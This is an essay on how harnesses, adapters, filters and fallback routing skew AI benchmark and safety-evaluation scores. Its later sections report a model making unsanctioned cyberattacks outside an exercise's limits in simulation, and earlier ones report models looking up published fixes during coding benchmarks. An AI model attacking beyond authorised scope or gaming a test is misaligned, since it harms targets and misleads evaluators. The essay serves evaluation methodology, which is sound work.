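A score gap between two harnesses means little unless we know how much scores vary between runs of the same harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified had a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and harness. Many published gains from a new harness are no larger than this spread, and most come from single runs.

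Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent), with plain reruns as a baseline. For each pair of runs, they measured the share of tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share was 13 per cent after a rerun, 13 per cent after a change of harness and 26 per cent after a change of model.

They also checked whether any harness reliably won on particular tasks. With two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on the same task in both rounds of runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of them, about what chance would give. When they compared the two models instead, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the medians.

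One of their comparisons shows how a single run can mislead about harness effects. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

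Some harness effects did exceed the noise. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. In 34 attempts, the model's reply hit a 32,000-token limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue; 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt failed because of the limit. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation that cut-off replies lowered OpenCode's score, but does not establish it (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

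The TAUBench experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* has much less data, with one trial of 15 tasks for each of its 12 combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-4o had the largest swing, dropping 0.267, or four tasks, from the standard tool-calling scaffold to "react". When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold and changed nothing, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867.

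The twofold ratio of the scaffold swing (0.267) to the noise (0.133) overstates the scaffold effect, because 0.267 is the widest gap among four scaffolds for the most sensitive of three models, while 0.133 comes from a single rerun. If a rerun typically changes two outcomes in 15, four runs of one model with the same scaffold would span about 0.14 on average, and the widest of three such spans would be about 0.19. No single model's scores differed significantly between scaffolds. The better evidence for a scaffold effect is that the "react" scaffold came last for all three models. If scaffolds made no difference, the same scaffold would come last for all three about one time in 16.

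### Scores can move without changing the ranking

A harness that lowers every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that lowers one model's score by two points more than another's can reverse their order if they are one point apart. A harness's effect on average scores is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a leaderboard.

In *Harness-Bench*, which compared ten models across seven harnesses, the gap between a model's best and worst average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Six models got their lowest score with Nanobot, the weakest harness overall. GPT-5.6 Sol still ranked first with every harness except Nanobot, where it trailed GLM-5.3-Flash by 0.7 points.

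Second place was much less stable, with five different models taking it across the six harnesses that Sol led. Those five models' averages over all seven harnesses lie within 0.7 points of one another, so almost any disturbance would reorder them. Each model ran only once with each harness, so we can't tell how many of the changes would also have appeared if the same harness had been rerun.

The largest interactions are too large to be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B scored about 24 points lower with the Goose harness than its own average and Goose's average would predict, and Kimi-K3 scored 7 points lower than predicted with Claude Code. To check the smaller interactions, the researchers chose the best harness for each model on some tasks, then compared this choice with a single shared harness on other tasks. Matching harnesses to models changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points,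 but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

So most of the apparent best pairings for average score did not carry over to new tasks. This is not evidence against the bad pairings, such as Qwen in Goose, because a sensible shared harness already avoids them. The choice of score also matters. *Harness-Bench* gives partial credit for unfinished work, and stronger models' average scores varied less between harnesses. But Sol's rate of fully completed tasks still varied by 9 points, and GLM-5.3's by 13.5.

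Rankings of harnesses are no more reliable. In *MedicalHarness*, the best harness's lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in only two of 20 pairings of model and task type. In both, the leading harness was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers should not treat an agent's score as a property of its model unless they know the harness, because the model and harness produce the score jointly. They claim that on long tasks, among leading models of similar capability, the harness often matters as much as the model or more, and they call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Published comparisons rarely describe the harness or hold it constant, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that gains from better harnesses are regularly credited to models.

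On public leaderboards, the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in SEAL. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one scaffold and 34 per cent in another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are observational, since different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. These gaps are also among the largest available, so they are a better guide to how large harness effects can be than to their typical size.

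A controlled experiment tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The simplest harness did not compress old context, retry after tool failures or check the model's work. The other two added these features in stages.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
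| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the three models never scored more than 5 points apart in the same harness. The harness accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in these averages, the model for 3 per cent and the interaction between them for 9 per cent.

The evidence that the harness affects scores is convincing here, but the evidence for an effect on rankings is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and counted six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. The two runs of each combination of model and harness never differed by more than one task. At the rates of change that Liu and Han measured on the same benchmark, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three. I can't explain this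 stability, which makes the noise in the experiment look smaller than it probably is.

The experiment also had tight limits of 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply. Its best score was 65.5 per cent. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running in mini-SWE-agent with up to 300 steps, solved 68 per cent of Liu and Han's 490 tasks, which come from the same benchmark and have a similar mix of difficulty. A harness that saves steps and context will help most when both are scarce.

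The theoretical half of Zhang and colleagues' argument borrows from control theory. Because the model receives only what the harness gives it, they treat recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks as properties of the harness, and conclude that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback. But a model with shell access can get some feedback itself by rerunning a test or rereading a file. Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell and never summarises old context, performed about as well as Claude Code, the most elaborate of their harnesses. Across four models, the average difference was 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

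The theory fits the results better when a task outgrows the model's context. *MedicalHarness* includes an experimental harness whose parts the researchers could switch off one at a time. With input limited to about 65,000 tokens, switching off summaries made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B run out of context in 67 of 72 attempts at the web tasks, and its success rate fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. The same change had no clear effect on the clinical calculations, which fit easily within the limit.

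The recommendation to disclose the harness holds even if the strong thesis is false. Papers often attribute gains of 2 to 4 points to the model, and a harness effect of 5 points is enough to put those gains in doubt. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" that records a harness's tools, context handling, limits, retries, checks, logs and permissions. They also ask testers either to run all models in one stated harness or to vary both model and harness, using at least two of each.

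The card has a field for network access, and Liu and Han's discarded early runs show why it is needed. With internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. A leaderboard that omitted this setting would have made the DeepSeek and Qwen models look much better at programming.

Even if everyone used one standard harness, disclosing it would still matter because the resulting ranking would hold only for that harness. Some say that separating the model from the harness is artificial because customers buy them together. Zhang and colleagues accept this for decisions about what to deploy but reject it for claims about models, and I think they are right on both points. However, disclosing that two models ran in different harnesses does not tell the reader how much of the gap came from the models and how much from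 the harnesses.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues divide the average variance of a model's scores across harnesses by the average variance of scores across models within a harness. The same ratio can be calculated for other studies from their published scores.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Runs per combination | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 7 × 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.04 |
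| *MedicalHarness* | 5 × 5 | 3 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| *Harness-Bench* | 10 × 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| *The Double Measurement Confound*, TAUBench | 3 × 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 2 | 7.8 |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of models they tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, so the differences between models, which form the ratio's denominator, are small. Liu and Han's models ranged from one that solved about a quarter of the hard tasks to one that solved four-fifths. Removing those two models raises their ratio from 0.04 to 0.35, and removing the two weakest models from *Harness-Bench* raises its ratio from 0.55 to 0.96.

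The Binding Constraint Thesis covers only comparable models, so results from a wide range of models do not refute it. But this restriction also makes the thesis easy to satisfy, because when models are chosen for their nearly equal scores, even modest harness effects can exceed the differences between them. Studies still need to test whether the harnesses people actually use produce very different scores. Liu and Han found that on coding tasks they mostly do not.

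The range of harnesses matters in the same way. Comparing a deliberately bare harness with a carefully built one produces more variance than comparing three finished products. In *Harness-Bench*, without the two weakest models, Nanobot alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variance between harness averages.

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger study than the others, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and three trials of 6,627 tasks. The models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and each ran in both a shared harness, Terminus-2, and its developer's own harness. About 75 per cent of the variation in scores was between benchmarks, because some are harder than others. The researchers therefore gave each benchmark its own baseline in their statistical model and estimated one effect for each AI model and one for each harness. The model effects spanned a range of 0.451, and the harness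 effects a range of 0.087.

Averaging over 54 benchmarks hides harness effects that differ between tasks. A harness that gains ten points on web tasks and loses ten on coding would seem to have no effect. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness's share was 25 per cent for finding facts in long records and 5 per cent for calculations, with the same models and harnesses. Ranges also tend to be wider in larger groups. Eight values drawn from one distribution span about 1.4 times as much as four, so part of the 5.2 comes from having twice as many models as harnesses.

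Researchers also treat the interaction between model and harness differently. Zhang and colleagues count it as part of the harness effect in stating their thesis, while Shi and colleagues leave it out of both ranges. In the ratio above, it adds equally to the numerator and the denominator. *MedicalHarness* proves that the ratio therefore exceeds 1 only when the harness's average effect has more variance than the model's. Two studies could report the same ratio even if rankings were stable in one and constantly reversed in the other.

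Too few reruns push the ratio towards 1, because luck adds similar amounts to both variances. The single-run ratios, 0.55 and 2.7, are therefore probably both closer to 1 than the true values. If 7 to 13 per cent of outcomes in *Harness-Bench* change on a rerun, as in Liu and Han's study, luck would account for roughly a third to two-thirds of the apparent interaction among its eight stronger models.

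Finally, a ratio of variances looks more dramatic than the same comparison in points. A variance ratio of 7.8 means scores spread about 2.8 times as widely across harnesses as across models.

### From whole harnesses to adapters

An adapter's effect can be as large as that of the whole harness, or larger. A good set of tools can offset the damage from a bad adapter, so that two harnesses score alike. Researchers also tend to repair obvious connection faults before they measure anything. *MedicalHarness* raised OpenClaw's limit on reply length because the default had cut off tool calls on 15 of the 32 calculation tasks. Zheng and colleagues' scores of 19.1 and 73.4 per cent show how much an unrepaired connection to a benchmark can lower a score.

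Some of these studies confound the adapter with the harness. *MedicalHarness*, like Liu and Han, put a translation layer between Claude Code and other companies' models. For one model, HY4-Preview, Liu and Han's proxy moved Claude Code's mid-conversation system messages into the user's messages. Claude Code passed 23 and 24 of the hard tasks in its two runs with that model, close to the other harnesses, so the change did no visible harm. If it had, the study would have recorded the harm as a weakness of Claude Code.

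Several of the clearest harness effects come from work that adapters also perform. OpenCode's losses with Qwen3.8-27B came from truncated replies. The tool-calling scaffold in TAUBench silently discards all but the first of several simultaneous tool calls and ends the attempt if a call is malformed, while the "react" scaffold lets the attempt continue after a malformed call. In *MedicalHarness*, the harnesses differed mainly in how often attempts ended with an answer. On calculations and record searches, that share varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses, but on questions that every harness answered, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

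Even where a grader looks for the answer can change the result. In the same study, about one answer in six appeared only in the model's final reply and not in the file the task had asked for. The researchers accepted answers in either place, but grading only the file would have changed the harnesses' ranking.

The pattern of harness effects therefore carries over to adapters more than their average size does. Most combinations of model and harness differ by little more than reruns do, but a few score much lower because the model does not fit the interface. The Hermes harness, for example, hides its tools behind a search function. Turning that function off raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate from 0.17 to 0.50 on 12 web tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate stayed at zero on 24 tasks, although it now used the browser in all of them instead of three. Comparing its scores would not have revealed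 that the search function had kept it from using the browser in most of the tasks, but this was obvious from the transcripts.

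## Adapters in safety evaluations

GPT-OSS-120B scored zero on web tasks with the browser hidden, but it had hardly tried any of them. If those tasks had been attacks on a computer network, the score would have been falsely reassuring.

Safety evaluations have two main purposes. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a network. A propensity evaluation measures whether it will, for instance by counting how often it complies with harmful requests. Adapters can distort both. Errors that make a model look safe are usually more serious, because a developer or a government may approve a release based on them.

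### Which way the error points

A translation layer that loses tool calls lowers a model's score on a hacking test just as it does on a programming test. But developers have much less reason to look for a software fault when their model does badly at hacking than when it does badly at programming, so I expect such faults to last longer in dangerous-capability tests.

Adapters and provider filters can each raise or lower a model's measured refusal rate. An adapter that drops the system message lowers the rate if the message forbade the task, and raises it if the message explained that the work was an authorised security test. A provider's filter blocks certain requests before the model answers, and its effect on the rate depends on how the harness scores those requests. Suppose a model would decline 40 of 100 requests, and the provider adds a filter that blocks 30 of those 40 along with 10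 that the model would have answered. If the harness counts blocked requests as refusals, the refusal rate rises to 50 per cent. If it excludes them as failed calls, 10 refusals remain among 60 requests, and the rate falls to 17 per cent.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which test whether a model can be talked out of its rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so two testers could send the same prompts to the same model and measure different refusal rates. A gateway that sends everyone's requests under one account adds further uncertainty.

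Testers sometimes need to turn the filters off. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the limits of an exercise. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action had any real effect. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity because it wanted to know what the model attempts. With them on, a blocked attack could have been mistaken for a decision not to attack. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

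### Declined, failed or never arrived

A hypothetical test has 200 tasks, each requiring a model to reach a protected file in a simulated network. The tester calls model V directly and model W through an adapter.

| Outcome | V, directly | W, through the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 40 | 40 |
| Declined | 120 | 10 |
| Tried and failed | 40 | 50 |
| Request never arrived | 0 | 100 |

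Both models score 20 per cent, and a grader that checks only whether the file is safe would mark both harmless in 80 per cent of cases. W declined only 10 of the 100 requests that reached it. But if the harness records every task without an attempt as a refusal, W's refusal rate is 55 per cent and V's is 60, so the two look about equally cautious.

The score understates the ability of both models, for different reasons. V completed half of the 80 tasks it tried, and W completed 44 per cent of the 90 it tried. If the adapter lost requests at random, W would have completed about 80 of the 200 tasks through a working connection, twice its recorded score. If the adapter lost only requests with long lists of tools, the lost tasks may differ from the rest, and this estimate may be far off.

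Without any assumption about the missing attempts, the tester can give only upper and lower limits. V might have failed or completed all 120 tasks it declined, so its success rate with refusals removed lies between 20 and 80 per cent, and W's lies between 20 and 75 per cent. These limits are too wide to rank the models, but they show that 20 per cent should not be reported as the most that either can do.

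To fill in such a table, the tester has to log the text that reached the model, the model's raw output and the actions that reached the test environment. Only a reply from the model itself counts as a refusal, so a block by a filter needs its own row. If the raw output contains a tool call that a parser lost, the model attempted the action. That attempt may be the finding in a propensity test, even though nothing happened in the simulated network, but in a capability test the result is missing because nobody knows whether the action would have worked.

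### Whose score is it after a fallback?

Some providers send a flagged request to a different model instead of blocking it. Artificial Analysis (2026) encountered this in June, when it tested Claude Fable 5 for Anthropic before release. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's output). When the safeguards flag a message, a fallback can send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

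Opus 4.8 took over in about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' combined index, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic had said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The two figures are compatible, since one counts tasks and the other sessions, and ordinary users probably ask fewer chemistry questions than a benchmark contains.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the test of hard academic questions, the safeguards flagged 9 per cent of the tasks. The published score was 53 per cent, a little over 7 points above Opus 4.8's own. If *f* is Fable's success rate on the questions it answered and *o* is Opus's on the ones it took over, then

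0.91*f* + 0.09*o* = 0.53

If Opus did as well on the questions it took over as on the whole exam, about 46 per cent, *f* is about 54 per cent. If Fable had kept that 8-point lead on the flagged questions, its score without the fallback would have been less than a point higher, which hardly matters for a general ranking. Without these assumptions, that score could be anywhere from 44 per cent (if Opus answered every flagged question correctly and Fable would have missed them all) to 62 per cent (if Opus missed them all and Fable would have answered them all correctly).

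An adapter that did not support the fallback could distort the comparison more. If the flagged questions came back as refusals and the grader marked them wrong, the score would be about 49 per cent under the same assumption about Opus, and Fable would lose more than half of its lead.

In a safety evaluation, the flagged topics may make up most of the test. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions and the fallback sends 80 of them to the older model. If the newer model can answer 60 per cent of questions and the older one 30 per cent, the system gets 12 + 24 = 36 correct. That score is a fair measurement of the product the public would use, but it is 24 points too low as an estimate of what the newer model's weights can do. The weights' full capability matters if someone steals them or the provider relaxes the safeguards for certain customers.

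So the score describes a system of two models and a rule for choosing between them. Artificial Analysis labelled it that way, listing Opus 4.8 as the fallback next to Fable's effort setting. Such a score does not measure a single ability ξ. Because the fallback also selects by topic, it can produce DIF on the science questions without affecting the others. A tester who wants to measure the abilities of both models has to record which model answered each item and test the newer one separately on the items it never received.

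### How large a difference appears when nothing important changes

Comparisons of refusal rates or bias scores, like comparisons of harnesses, need a noise floor, which is a baseline for ordinary variation. Kumar measured one for bias tests in different languages in *Lost in Translation* (October 2026). Auditors often translate English test items, find a lower stereotype score in a language such as Hindi, and conclude that the model is less biased in that language.

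Kumar tested ten open models in eight languages with 362 English items and their translations. Each item gives a text with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two continuations, with 0.5 meaning no preference. To measure how much rewording alone changes the score (the noise floor), Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them. The average score moved by about 0.008, even though the language and meaning stayed the same.

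The average English score was 0.536. Scores fell in translation for every model and language, by 0.007 in Spanish and by 0.026 to 0.030 in Korean, Swahili and Hindi. The Spanish drop is no larger than the change from rewording the English, but the drops in the other three languages are clearly larger.

Most of the floor comes from the limited number of items. If the change in each item's score has a standard deviation of σ and the true average change is zero, the average over *n* items will typically differ from zero by σ√(2/(π*n*)). With σ = 0.20 and *n* = 360, that is 0.008. Halving the floor would take four times as many items.

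Kumar also checked whether the test could detect a real shift by adding shifts of known size to the reworded English data. It found a shift of 0.06 in 94 per cent of runs but one of 0.02 in only 19 per cent, so a result of "no significant difference" would have been weak evidence that nothing had changed. Mistakes in the software could produce the same result. When Kumar deliberately read the labels of one dataset backwards and assigned the answer roles in another by their order, no language showed a reliable drop, and neither mistake caused a warning.

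Even the real drops did not show that the models were fairer. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only at 0.23 with its score after translation. Scores in most languages stayed as far from 0.5 as in English. The models still had preferences, but on different items or in different directions, which partly cancelled out in the average. Kumar could not tell whether the models hold different associations in each language or the translations changed what the items express.

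A tester could estimate the floor for adapters by rerunning the same connection and by making changes that should not matter, such as rewording the system message without altering its meaning. Kumar's scoring was deterministic, so reruns would have shown no variation, but testing a model that samples its replies requires both methods. The floor depends on which changes the tester considers harmless. Kumar's floor was smallest with German, where the round trip often returned the original sentence, and largest with Japanese.

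Suppose a refusal test has 300 requests. Two direct runs with slightly different wording disagree on 24 of them. A direct run and an adapter run disagree on 66, of which the model refused 34 only in the direct run and 32 only through the adapter. The refusal rate differs by less than one percentage point, and McNemar's test finds no significant difference. But the direct and adapter runs disagree almost three times as often as the two direct runs, so the adapter is probably changing which requests the model refuses. If the 34 include the most dangerous requests, this is a serious fault that the overall refusal rate doesn't show.

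The tester could also copy Kumar's check by deleting the system message from a known number of requests. If the analysis does not detect 15 deletions, the tester cannot use it to rule out an accidental fault of that size.

### Comparisons between developers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reports that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and warned that its familiarity with its own models and differences in access made exact comparison difficult.

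The interfaces limited which comparisons were possible. OpenAI left out its tests of developer messages, which rank between system and user messages in its format, because the two companies structure these roles differently. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best. Leaving out a test or a model is better than running it through a poor translation, but the results then cover only what both formats support.

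Some of the remaining items probably favoured Claude. To test whether a user can talk a model out of its system instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had found weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. Claude did slightly better than o3, the best OpenAI model. Because the conversations had been selected for their effect on OpenAI's models, that small lead is weak evidence of which company's models resist new attacks better. In another test, Claude matched OpenAI's models only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

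Government institutes have since controlled the connection more firmly when comparing models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran the weights on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings, including preserved reasoning, and gave every model the same simple agent and the same token budgets. To rule out a configuration error, it first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond.

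That is a good check of the settings, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and would not reveal a broken tool parser. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. A fault that lost every tool call probably does not explain the gap, because DeepSeek also solved 74 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, which requires tools. It also lagged on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A smaller fault remains possible. CAISI attributes its generally low SWE-bench scores to differences in prompts, scaffolding and budgets.

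The 32 per cent is also partly an estimate. DeepSeek attempted only some of the hacking challenges, and CAISI filled in the rest with an item response model that has no term for the adapter. If DeepSeek's adapter made certain challenges harder, the loss would appear in the estimate as lower ability.

In July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was then available only as a hosted service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. Kimi's overall cyber score therefore rests on 41 tasks from one benchmark and has a wider interval than the other models' scores. For the closed American models, the institutes tested with system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi's safeguards were apparently still on, but they did not stop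 it from attempting the attacks, so this difference probably had little effect on the ranking.

On The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. That one success adds little to the ranking, since a 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from near zero to 45 per cent. But it shows that Kimi can sometimes complete such an attack unaided against a weakly defended network with no active defenders.

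### The setup error in Zero Energy

AISI's newest test is a simulated company network with no planted weakness. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault ended early, instead of counting it as a failure of the model.

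A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold. The fault was in the test environment, not the adapter, and it made attacks easier, whereas a lost tool call makes them harder. The Astra results are therefore weaker evidence that the models can break in from outside. If Sol had the same extra access, its failures are stronger evidence of limited ability, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

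AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards off, no internet access and no security staff responding to the attack. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The results therefore don't show how often the public product would refuse such a task. They also don't compare developers, since all three models came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the same network later, and will need to record whether those models start with the same accidental access.

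### What a threshold needs that a ranking does not

A fault that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can change a decision based on a threshold. Suppose a developer promises extra security for any model that completes at least half of a set of attack tasks. Two models would complete 55 and 45 per cent of the tasks through a good connection, but an adapter lowers each score by 12 points, to 43 and 33. The ranking and the gap are still correct, but the developer doesn't apply the extra security that the first model should have triggered.

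Thresholds in practice are less tidy than a percentage. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI scaled up the testing of its safeguards for Astra when preliminary results meant that it "cannot rule out" this level. Such a decision depends on an upper limit for the model's ability, whereas a ranking uses the best estimate.

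Failures put an upper limit on a model's success rate only if the adapter worked. If a model fails ten independent attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is 26 per cent, since a model with a higher rate would fail all ten less than one time in twenty. If an adapter fault silently ruins half of all attempts at random, the same ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 52 per cent. More attempts would lower the limit without revealing the fault.

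When a model fails a safety evaluation, the tester needs evidence that a capable model would have succeeded through the same adapter. The tester can replay a known solution through the adapter and check that every action reaches the environment, or use the adapter to run a model that has already solved the task through a different connection. Rankings often don't need such a check, because a top-ranked model has usually succeeded.

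### Whether the strongest elicitation settles the matter

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by improving its prompts, tools, budgets and settings. Some people think adapter differences do not matter for safety because a tester can take the best result from any set-up. This reasoning is sound for one purpose, showing that a model has a capability. A model that designs and completes a dangerous attack in one valid test is capable of that attack, even if it fails when tested through a worse adapter.

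A model may be able to do better than its best result so far. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* relays the caveat that more computing power might have improved its performance. Thesis9 reports that AISI likewise describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Success under strong elicitation can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but after a failure, the decision still depends on how hard the testers tried and whether their requests reached the model.

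The best score from several set-ups can also be too high. If every set-up is equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of five will exceed the true value by about 3.5 points on average. A developer that tries five harnesses on its own model and one on a rival's will therefore tend to find its own more capable. Rerunning the winning set-up on new tasks removes this bias, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the environment that every run shares. The extra access in Zero Energy was such a flaw, so AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement from an existing foothold separately.

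The strongest elicitation may be the wrong way to measure propensity. Switching off the filters and telling a model that an attack is authorised helps a tester measure what the model can do. To measure how often the released product would refuse a member of the public, the tester needs a separate test with the product's own system message, filters, account rules and fallback in place.
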